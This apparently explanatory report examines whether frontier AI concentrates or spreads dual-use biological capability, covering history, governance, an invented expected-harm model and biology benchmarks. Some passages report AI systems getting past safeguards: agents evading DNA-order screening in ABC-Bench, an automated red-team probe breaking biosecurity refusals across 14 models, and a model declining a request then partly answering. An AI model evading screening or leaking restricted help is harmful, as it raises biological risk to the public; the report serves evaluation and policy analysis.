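# Dual-use biology in frontier AI models: who holds the capability and how it could be governed

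## Background: biological knowledge, AI models and the bodies involved

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge that can be used for good or harm. For most of the twentieth century, it existed in journals, laboratories and the heads of trained people. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now contain much of the written part, and a few companies own the most capable models. Researchers disagree about whether this concentrates or spreads the ability to cause biological harm, but companies and governments are already acting on one view or the other.

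### Dual use, biosafety and biosecurity

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, applies the term "dual-use" to knowledge, methods, products and technologies that come from legitimate research and that someone could use for harm. This definition appears in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). A harmless example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its open database holds more than 200 million structures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). A chemist can use a protein's shape to look for a drug that fits it, and someone who intends harm can read the same entry. Because both use the same data, the database has no separate dangerous part that could be removed.

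Nearly all of biology is dual-use in this loose sense, so WHO uses a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. WHO also distinguishes a hazard, which is anything that could do harm, from a risk, which takes into account how likely and how severe the harm would be. A dangerous fact inside an AI model is a hazard, and how much risk it adds depends on who can get at it and what else they have.

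Biosafety is the prevention of accidents, such as a researcher infecting herself or a pathogen leaking from a building. Biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate misuse, so it includes locks, background checks and control over who receives materials or information. A single site can fail at both. In 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk that was making a biological weapon accidentally released some of it over the city (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The leak was a biosafety failure, and the weapons production itself was the kind of misuse that biosecurity is meant to prevent.

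### Why written knowledge has not been enough

Scientists have published an enormous amount about disease, but very few people have ever used it to hurt anyone. This is partly because few people want to, and partly because reading about laboratory work does not enable a person to do it.

Sociologists of science call this missing skill tacit knowledge. People pick it up by doing a task or watching someone who can, and they struggle to write it down. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes three kinds. The first is knowledge that an expert could write down but never has. The second is bodily, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. The third belongs to a group, because it arises when specialists from different fields work together and no one member has all of it.

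Even using a pipette, the hand-held tool that biologists use to move tiny volumes of liquid, takes practice. Members of an amateur biology club in Manchester tried a routine, harmless experiment and found that the hardest part was getting the liquid where it was supposed to go. The more practised members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn. University students in an international biology competition had similar trouble, even with professors to guide them. One had hoped to learn laboratory work as well as computer modelling, but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. Published instructions often leave out this kind of practical skill. Jefferson and colleagues describe a well-known virology experiment in which a crucial step depended on craft know-how that was missing from the published protocols.

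Besides skill, making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment, money, time, and an organisation that can keep working through failed experiments. Most of the work remains even after a successful experiment, because producing the organism in quantity, storing it and delivering it are separate problems. Past state programmes took years to move from laboratory scale to production.

The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye made the counter-argument in 2009. They described synthetic biology, the attempt to make living things as easy to engineer as machines, as an effort to eliminate the need for tacit knowledge, which would remove the barrier if it succeeded. Jefferson and colleagues replied that manufacturers assemble aircraft from standard, well-understood parts, but this doesn't mean a member of the public can build and fly one. That is a fair reply to the claim that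 standard parts make skill unnecessary, but it is weaker when applied to AI, which nobody was considering in 2014. Much of what the amateurs lacked was someone to ask when an experiment went wrong, and a chatbot can at least attempt that job. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares still count hands-on skill and physical execution as substantial barriers in their 2026 review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

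### Who could do such work before AI

In the twentieth century, mostly states had the capability to develop biological weapons. By the outbreak of the Second World War, the Soviet Union and Japan had the largest programmes, and Britain, Canada and the United States built their own in the years around the war. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. At about the same time, Zilinskas writes, the Soviet leadership decided to start a much bigger programme based on the new techniques of genetic engineering. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but violated it from the start, keeping the programme at a higher level of secrecy than its nuclear weapons.

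Much of the Soviet bioweapons work went on inside Biopreparat, which was outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, puts its staff at some 40,000, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers, and the whole Soviet effort at about 70,000 people. Those totals come from Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, and outsiders cannot check them against the files, which remain classified. Even at half those totals, the work was on an industrial scale. However, size did not guarantee results. According to one Biopreparat scientist, the earlier Soviet programme had become so unproductive by the late 1960s that the military command thought of closing it.

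The response to the Soviet Union's collapse suggests that governments thought expertise was the scarce ingredient in weapons programmes. Thousands of weapons scientists stopped receiving their pay. Newspapers reported that Iran was offering some of them up to $5,000 a month, at a time when even senior staff were owed salaries averaging $100. A centre in Moscow, funded by the United States, the European Union, Japan and others, responded with research grants of roughly $400 to $700 a month to keep such scientists in peaceful work at home. Tucker also worried about stolen documents and samples, but the largest programme he describes paid scientists to stay where they were. More than twenty years before chatbots, he also raised the risk of "moonlighting by modem", in which an underpaid expert would advise a foreign weapons project by e-mail and fax.

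Groups without a state behind them have a much thinner record. Bioterrorism makes up about 0.02% of all terrorist attacks, by an estimate that *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025) cites. Jefferson and colleagues count three confirmed attempts against people:

- In 1984 the Rajneesh cult made diners ill in Oregon restaurants, hoping to keep voters away from a local election.
- Between 1990 and 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to release biological agents.
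- In 2001 someone posted anthrax letters to American media offices and members of Congress, causing at least 22 infections and five deaths.

Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example in debates about biological weapons because the cult had money, trained scientists, a well-equipped laboratory and years to work, all of which a lone amateur lacks. Its ten separate attempts failed and, as far as anyone knows, it made nobody ill with a biological agent, yet it carried out the chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. From this contrast, one study of the cult suggested that biological weapons demand more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) reports that suggestion with some scepticism. Other scholars hold that all science involves tacit knowledge, and the sociologist Harry Collins has found it even in the use of a bread machine that comes with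 a manual.

Three cases are a small sample, and they are only the public ones. Jeff Alstott, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the classified record held "fairly recent close-ish calls". *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes him and describes a split among experts. One camp points to the practical difficulties and the absence of major attacks. The other points to experiments in which researchers built viruses from commercially available inputs, and to barriers that seem to be falling. The history supports the first camp's view of the past, but it cannot show how long the difficulties will last, because these groups all worked without today's tools.

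### Two kinds of AI system

Those tools come in two main kinds. A general-purpose model is trained on a broad range of text and other data, and can discuss many subjects, including biology. It can find and combine scientific information, help plan experiments, write software and suggest why something did not work. A biological AI tool like AlphaFold is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules.

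A useful but rough distinction, which the Federation of American Scientists took from a 2025 meeting of more than fifty specialists, is that general-purpose models may lower the barriers for people with little training, while biological tools may raise the ceiling on what experts can attempt. A few companies own the strongest general-purpose models, whereas one survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The possible protections also differ. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a request made in words, but most biological tools take in a sequence and return a sequence, a shape or a score. Their input doesn't state a purpose that could be grounds for refusal, so any protection has to come from outside the model.

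The division is becoming less clear. Developers now connect general-purpose models to biological software and laboratory robots, and Anthropic's Claude has designed new proteins that worked when researchers tested them.

### Hosted models and open weights

How a person gets access to a model matters as much as what kind of model it is. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

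With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Every request and answer passes through those servers, so the company can inspect or block exchanges, close accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot see how people use the downloaded copies and cannot recall them. Users can also retrain the model, and researchers have shown that retraining can remove the developer's protections. Chan and colleagues consider release the decisive step because monitoring, revocation and the screening of answers all depend on the developer still being in control. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as releasing weights only to researchers the developer has vetted.

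This report distinguishes between what a model can do (capability), who decides which people may use it (access), and who can see how they use it (visibility). A company that hosts its own model has the capability, controls access and can see how people use the model. Publishing the weights gives everyone the capability, and leaves nobody able to control access or see all the ways people use the model.

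### Safeguards, classifiers and capability thresholds

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as account bans and monitoring of use over time. Developers combine several because each can fail.

A classifier is a separate program that checks the user's questions and the model's answers, and blocks whatever it flags as dangerous. Its makers have to choose how strict it should be, because a stricter classifier catches more of the dangerous material but will also sometimes block a vaccine researcher's ordinary question. Users cannot switch off the classifier on a hosted model, but anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave it out.

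A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add stronger protections. The developer writes the threshold down in advance and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the stronger protections are supposed to be in place before release. In biology, the tests are often meant to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other available resources, such as a search engine and a library. Companies set their own thresholds without a common standard, so a model that reaches one company's threshold might fall short of another's.

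### The bodies involved

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They decide what to release and to whom, and for hosted models only they see the raw usage records. They compete with one another, but the leading developers also compare safety methods and exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

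Two government bodies test AI companies' models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which looks for national-security risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Separate and much older government laboratories, such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, employ people who lawfully handle dangerous organisms in buildings designed for that work. AI companies have few other ways to find out whether their models' advice would work in practice.

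DNA synthesis companies come further along the chain. They make genetic material to order for research and medicine, turning digital designs into physical molecules. For this reason, many of them check what customers order and who they are, a practice known as synthesis screening that governments have begun to write into rules. Public health agencies come last. They watch for outbreaks, prepare vaccines and treatments, and organise the response. Most of this work is the same whether a disease arose naturally, accidentally or deliberately.

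WHO advises all of them but has no authority over them. In its guidance, it asks governments to keep their rules up to date and research institutions to review risky work. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) adds a passage on the private sector, but the passage refers to companies "operating in the life sciences domain", which only loosely describes a chatbot developer.

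The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that the Soviet Union signed but violated, forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons. It has no verification body, whereas inspectors can visit chemical plants under the chemical weapons treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps account of nuclear material. Chan and colleagues doubt that copying those systems would be simple, because biological materials and digital files are much harder to count than uranium. Enforcement falls instead to national authorities. Many of them, as *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) explains, use lists of dangerous organisms and license the people who hold them. That approach suited a world in which the threat was a large state programme in specialised buildings, but it does not require a licence from an AI company that holds no organisms.

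## The argument: does AI concentrate biological capability or spread it?

Licences and lists of dangerous organisms work best when few organisations can do dangerous work. Participants at the 2025 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that many official methods of assessing biological risk assume that few can, usually implicitly. AI could undermine that assumption both by lowering barriers for beginners, which the participants called diffusion, and by extending what experts can do, which they called amplification. Other writers worry that AI will give a few companies a great deal of biological capability. These claims can all be true at once, which is one reason the debate is confusing.

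### The case for concentration

The argument that AI concentrates biological capability starts with who owns the models. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies have built modern AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, calls the result "a public problem in private hands". The government is responsible for protecting the public, but a handful of companies employ most of the people who understand the models. By the report's figures, the United States also has about 74% of the world's computing power for AI, and private owners hold almost 94% of that.

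A frontier lab also has versions of its models that the public never gets. Because safeguards are added to a model that already works, the lab can keep a copy that answers questions the public version refuses, and outsiders can use that copy only with the lab's permission. The lab also chooses who may use the public version and keeps the usage records on its servers. SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026) that companies make these decisions largely on their own, with uneven results.

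The argument is about who controls the capability, and it is compatible with a company letting millions of people use the models it owns. It does not imply that anyone at an AI company wants to start an epidemic.

### The case for spread

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the best-known version of the opposite case, that AI spreads biological capability, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. A biological attack requires both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks few people have both. People able to carry one out have probably trained for years and have careers to lose, while people who want to kill strangers usually lack the patience or skill. A sufficiently good AI model would supply the missing skill by guiding such a person over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair.

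AI agents could also spread biological capability. An agent is a general-purpose model connected to software that lets it plan and carry out a series of steps by itself. Non-specialists find biological AI tools hard to use because they have to pick the right tool, prepare its input and interpret its output. An agent could do this for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that this would lower the barrier even if AI never advanced biology, by giving people easier access to what already exists. It also warns that agents may learn to reproduce parts of restricted tools from published science. A tool's owner could then lose exclusive control of it without a leak. The brief collects experts' concerns and calls them preliminary, so it is better evidence of what the labs worry about than of how much agents help.

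*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, were less worried about terrorists. They reasoned that most terrorist groups want a dramatic attack that everyone can see and attribute to them, and a disease outbreak is slow and ambiguous. Apocalyptic groups might not mind this, but they are few and small. Storage, transport and delivery would also remain difficult, even with an excellent AI adviser.

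However, the same summary concludes that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation" and that the technical barriers seem low. Those judgements are hard to reconcile. If the barriers are low, a lack of intent explains why attacks are so rare, and making expertise easier to get should change little. But if they are high, they may be what has protected people so far, and AI could make a large difference by lowering them.

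Amodei accepts much of the point about intent and calls it the best objection to his view. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and takes months of work that most disturbed individuals would not finish. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But motives change, and one attacker among millions of people over several years would be enough. The remaining disagreement is about how much the rarity of the motive reduces the risk, which improvements in AI models will not settle.

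### Capability, access and visibility move separately

Some of the dispute arises because people use "concentration" to describe capability, control over access, and visibility of use, each of which can become more or less concentrated independently of the others.

Suppose a company releases a stronger hosted model to the public. The company still holds the capability and can close any account, but millions of people can now use that capability, subject to the safeguards. Knowledge of what people ask becomes more concentrated, because questions they once took to a library or a colleague now pass through one company's computers.

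In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter that overruled Anthropic's decision about who could use its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without changing what the models could do. The Commerce Secretary placed export controls on both models after another company said it had got past Mythos's safeguards, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The concern was hacking rather than biology. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. About two weeks later, after talks between the company and the government, Fortune reported that access was back.

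Publishing a model's weights changes all three at once, and the lost visibility is hard to get back. The Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, points out that people can use, alter and pass on open models under a pseudonym.

Agents make it harder for a company to see how its model is used, even when it hosts the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can watch how their agents use biological tools but can't monitor all the tools that exist. A developer might see its agent send a request to a protein-design program and never learn what the user did with the result. Warning signs may also be spread across code, data and a long series of tool requests, and a monitor built to check a single question and answer would miss them.

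### A formula for expected harm

A simple sum shows why people who agree about the models can still disagree about the danger:

**Expected harm = the sum, over all groups, of (number who attempt) × (chance of success) × (severity).**

Severity is the amount of harm a successful attempt does, in arbitrary units. **All the numbers in this example are invented** and only show how the sum behaves.

| Group | Number who attempt | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Severity | Harm added by AI | Added harm with safeguards |
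|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Skilled | 10 | 5% | 10% | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | | | | | 5.9 | 4.09 |

With AI, expected harm from the unskilled group rises from 0.1 (1,000 × 0.01% × 1) to 1 (1,000 × 0.1% × 1), an increase of 0.9. Expected harm from the skilled group rises from 5 (10 × 5% × 10) to 10 (10 × 10% × 10), an increase of 5. AI therefore adds more expected harm through the skilled group, even though it multiplies the unskilled group's figure by ten and only doubles the skilled group's.

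The last column assumes that safeguards remove 90% of the harm added through the unskilled group and 20% of the harm added through the skilled group. Skilled people need less help, and their questions look more like ordinary research, so safeguards probably do less to stop them. The added harm falls from 5.9 to 4.09. Nearly all of the remaining harm comes from the skilled group, even though the 20% cut prevents more harm (1.0) than the 90% cut (0.81). If someone then leaks the model and people run it without safeguards, the added harm returns to 5.9.

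Changing one input can reverse this result. With 10,000 unskilled people making attempts instead of 1,000, AI would add 14 units, 9 of them through beginners, and the same safeguards would reduce the total to 4.9. The number of people who would try matters as much as any property of the model, and no test of a model can measure it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, models the risk of an epidemic caused deliberately, considering only individuals and very small groups. Its main scenario supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory and helps them plan an attack. With no new protections, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five experienced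 forecasters reviewed the work, and their typical estimates were similar but slightly lower.

Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than eightyfold difference. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of estimate altogether because there is no set of similar past events to base it on. That is a good reason to distrust the totals, but the model is still useful for finding which assumptions people disagree about.

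One of those assumptions seems at odds with Amodei's suspicion that people with more ability tend to have less motive. Righetti guesses that, among people with the ability, about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates. That makes the biologists ten times as likely to try. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a biologist with a grievance might choose biology simply out of familiarity. But if Righetti is closer to the truth, each newly capable person would add less danger than Amodei's essay suggests.

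The invented example leaves out defence. AI could also speed up vaccines and the detection of outbreaks, which would lower severity. The Livermore participants generally thought new technology would help the defenders on balance. Amodei expects less from defence, because a disease spreads by itself while treatment has to reach people one at a time. The example also leaves out deterrence. Someone who expects a company to read their questions, or a government to trace an attack, may never try, so visibility could reduce the number of attempts. Finally, the example leaves out accidents, because it counts only people who mean to do harm.

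### Accidents and the "gray zone"

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, August 2026) argues that the debate has neglected accidents. AI will probably make biological work faster and lead more people to try ambitious experiments. Most of that work will be useful, but some of the people doing it will have neither biosafety training nor a suitable facility.

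Sudarshan and Hersman call such people "gray zone" actors. Their examples include hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and new companies that handle dangerous materials at or beyond the limits of the usual safety rules. Their intentions are harmless or unclear, so a safeguard designed to detect malice could easily miss them.

The expected number of laboratory accidents is the number of experiments multiplied by the chance that each goes wrong. An AI model that explains safe handling might lower that chance, but accidents would still rise if the number of experiments grew faster than the chance fell. Nobody has published a count that would show whether AI-assisted work leads to more accidents overall, and GovAI has proposed a central register of accidents and near misses. Laboratory accidents are common but usually minor, as GovAI acknowledges, so a large increase in their number need not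 mean a large increase in deaths.

Other GovAI proposals would combine the two kinds of protection. Users of the riskiest biological models would have to show that they meet biosafety standards, and automated laboratories would need rules for when an experiment must stop. Training and containment mainly prevent accidents, but they also make it easier to notice someone working outside the rules. At present, an AI company may be able to see that a hobbyist is asking about a risky experiment, but the biosafety officials who would know how to respond cannot.

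### Easier control and single points of failure

Concentration makes control easier. If a few companies host the strongest models, a government knows which companies to contact, and an improved classifier applies to every user of a model as soon as the company installs it. The rest of biology is harder to control. Buchanan and colleagues report that the materials and expertise for biological weapons are more scattered than those for nuclear weapons, and that much of the relevant work is legitimate civilian activity.

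Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who may have powerful AI, which they call "nonproliferation", creates single points of failure. Thieves have to copy a model's weights only once, because the owner cannot recall the copy. Reliance on a few models also means that one flaw affects everybody who uses them. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They add that when only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers get the deep access that safety research needs.

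Insiders can enable unauthorised access to a model without stealing it. In April 2026, a group that included a contractor for Anthropic gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. The group had been using it continuously since its release and still had access when the story came out, Fortune reported, citing Bloomberg. The group apparently did not use the model for attacks. The model was running on systems that Anthropic was supposed to control, which suggests that a company can fail to notice unauthorised use even when it is able to monitor how people use its model. Amodei mentions an insider in biology, Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who appears to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters.

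Commercial pressure can weaken safeguards more gradually. Amodei says that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. A competitor that drops them saves that money while the public bears the extra risk, and Amodei notes that companies are not required to keep them. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise describes frontier model safeguards as mostly voluntary. Google has already slipped on a promise of openness. It agreed in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do, but Egan and colleagues say that it published only a brief document three weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after launch.

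Concentrated decisions can also be hard to challenge, whether a company or a government makes them. SecureBio credits Anthropic with giving defenders early access to its Mythos model, but calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to behave well. The government did no better in June, when officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut out foreign users, after informal talks and with no established process. A similar decision about biology would be even harder, because a biological model's advice has to be tested in a laboratory before anyone knows whether it works, while a hacking tool either breaks into a computer or fails.

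In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting AI models gains a few months at most, and that governments should instead strengthen the later barriers, such as checks on DNA orders and on access to dangerous materials. In the invented example, if such checks cut everyone's chance of success by 20%, the harm added by AI would fall from 5.9 to 4.72. The safeguards reduced it by more, but a leaked model would not undo the checks' effect, and the checks would also reduce the harm that existed before AI.

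This is a strong argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against restricting models at all. A few extra months are useful if defenders use them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that extra time can help. They also concede that governments have been bad at building these other defences. Amodei supports mandatory screening of DNA orders too, but in addition to safeguards on the models.

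### What each view predicts

Both sides expect AI models to keep getting better at biology, so rising test scores don't support one side over the other. The participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting warned against assuming, when interpreting such scores, that an impressive answer would work in a laboratory or that today's practical obstacles will last.

Trials with people should be more informative. If AI is spreading capability, beginners with a model should complete laboratory work that beginners without one cannot, and the gap should widen as models improve. If the need for practical skill still limits the capability to a few people, beginners should gain little, and people with laboratory experience should gain more.

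Another test is the gap between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones. The concentration view holds only if that gap stays large enough for a company's decision to withhold a model to matter. On the spread view, open models will catch up quickly, through independent progress or distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

Records of misuse are harder to interpret. If AI spreads biological capability, companies should find more untrained people getting further than they used to, whereas if it concentrates capability, the worrying cases should be rare and mostly involve skilled users or insiders. A clean record would fit either view, because AI companies have no record of what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

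## Tests of models: what they know compared with biologists

The easiest way to test what a model knows about biology is with an exam. Testers can give the same questions to every new release and to human biologists, and no one has to use the model for a real task. Such an exam, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, is called a benchmark. On the biology benchmarks that researchers cite most, the leading models now score higher than the biologists who took them, so most of the debate is about what those scores mean.

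### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test, designed to measure the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped to develop its 322 questions, many of which include an image. The questions cover problems in laboratory work, often ones the experts had run into themselves, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, so the test covers methods that ordinary virologists use and that someone could also misuse.

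For the human baseline, virologists answered questions from their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that they averaged 22.1%. Virologists can score this low and still know a good deal, because each question offers several statements and an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. In a hypothetical question with five statements, a virologist with a 74% chance of judging each statement correctly would have about a 22% chance (0.74⁵) of judging all five correctly.

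GPT-4o, then a standard OpenAI model, outscored 53% of the experts, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 95%. A year later, in April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. The latest published score is about 54%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from the summer of 2026.

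The gap between 22% and 54% is large, but the strict scoring exaggerates it. In the five-statement example, a score of 54% needs about 88% accuracy on each statement, while the virologists' 22% needs about 74%. Both "more than twice the score" and "somewhat better judgement on each statement" are fair descriptions of these results.

A 2025 article in AI Frontiers went much further, arguing that the chance of a deliberate release grows "by orders of magnitude" because a few hundred virologists come from the top programmes while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This treats every chatbot user as a virologist. In the expected-harm formula, it raises the number of capable people a millionfold. It doesn't account for how many of them would try or whether good answers would enable them to complete the work, and the test measures neither.

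SecureBio has since written harder exams. One of them, World-Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. Graders mark the written answers against lists of points that must and must not appear. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. It also outscored every human expert on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests. The human results are incomplete, however, because experts often answer only a subset of the questions.

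### From answering questions to doing tasks

Exam questions supply the relevant facts, which people doing real work have to select for themselves, so researchers have started to test agents as well. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three computer tasks related to assembling DNA. The agents had to plan pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join up correctly, write code for a laboratory robot that moves liquids, and try to get a sequence past the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders.

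The human comparison took 175 hours of work. Biologists had up to five hours for each task, without AI help. They had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Task | Biologists' average | Range of model scores | Models with a score, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 | 8 |
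| Getting past order screening | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 | 4 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 | 8 |

Every model with a score beat the median biologist on every task. But these were all programming tasks, which was where the biologists struggled most. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist planning DNA pieces would normally use a purpose-built design program rather than write new code. Nine to thirteen people attempted each task, and their results varied a lot. The scores show that agents are better than biologists at turning known biology into code, which is a narrower skill than biology as a whole.

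The models did worst on the screening task, the only one without a published procedure. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that this task may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity, because it required some biological creativity and the humans were most competitive on it. Models have since improved at it. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed set a new record on a similar task that SecureBio ran later. The model usually found a known way past one commercial screening program, although the testers judged the approach inconvenient in practice.

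Liu and colleagues also tested whether the robot code worked outside a simulator. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a standard commercial kit and harmless DNA. A human assistant, who contributed no biology, set up the robot, sent the model photographs of it and passed back error messages until the code ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better than in the simulated test, probably because the assistant kept reporting errors, whereas in the simulation the model didn't always check its own work.

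The Frontier Model Forum has raised the concern that agents might rebuild restricted biological tools from published science. When SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to recreate published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, the copies reached on average 82% of the originals' reported performance. If that holds for the riskiest tools, keeping a tool's software private will protect less than it used to once its paper is published.

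### Refusals and hidden ability

Refusals make all these scores harder to interpret. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 28 of the other 40 correctly, its score is 28% if refusals count as wrong answers and 70% if the refused questions are dropped. The lower score reflects what a member of the public would get from the model. The higher score is closer to what the model can do, but it is too high if the refused questions were the hardest. SecureBio had this problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of a test on especially worrying human pathogens and scored very well on the rest.

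This is why developers give testers access to versions of their models without the usual safeguards. Those tests measure capability, so the safeguards have to be tested separately. On the screening task in ABC-Bench, three recent Anthropic and OpenAI models refused every time, even though the testers had concealed the purpose of the request. But SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then supplied part of the answer anyway. In SecureBio's test, GPT-5.6 Sol with its public safeguards on refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of harmless ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests.

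To test whether safeguards hold when a determined user rephrases requests, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a model to probe 14 leading models. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that biological safeguards failed widely, in both open-weight and company-hosted models. The paper provides good evidence about the safeguards but weaker evidence about physical danger, since its claim that some altered sequences could be more infectious rests on computer predictions. Its abstract says that laboratory checks showed selected designs could be made, while its introduction says that, in a case study of three models, the team did not physically synthesize the designs for biosafety reasons.

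### General-purpose models as protein designers

Until recently, specialised biological AI tools designed new proteins, and general-purpose models could at most operate those tools. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models doing much of the design themselves by reasoning and writing code. The aim was to make small proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many medicines.

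GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional shapes for proteins intended to bind five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for each of the five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a leading specialised tool. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

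In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and of nanobodies, which are smaller relatives of antibodies. This was easier than designing new ones, and the models succeeded more often. Of the redesigned sequences, 128 of 182 nanobodies (70%) and 179 of 272 antibody fragments (66%) still bound.

On a computer benchmark for protein shapes, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal OpenAI model scored higher than RFdiffusion, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the requirements against RFdiffusion's 27.8%. Nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory, but it suggests that OpenAI has a model that is better at this work than the one it tested with real proteins.

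None of these experiments involved anything dangerous, and binding to a target is a long way from causing or curing a disease. The experiments matter because they weaken the division between chatbots that help beginners and specialist tools that help experts. Control may even become easier, but only while the capability stays in hosted models, where a company can screen requests.

### How scores become threshold decisions

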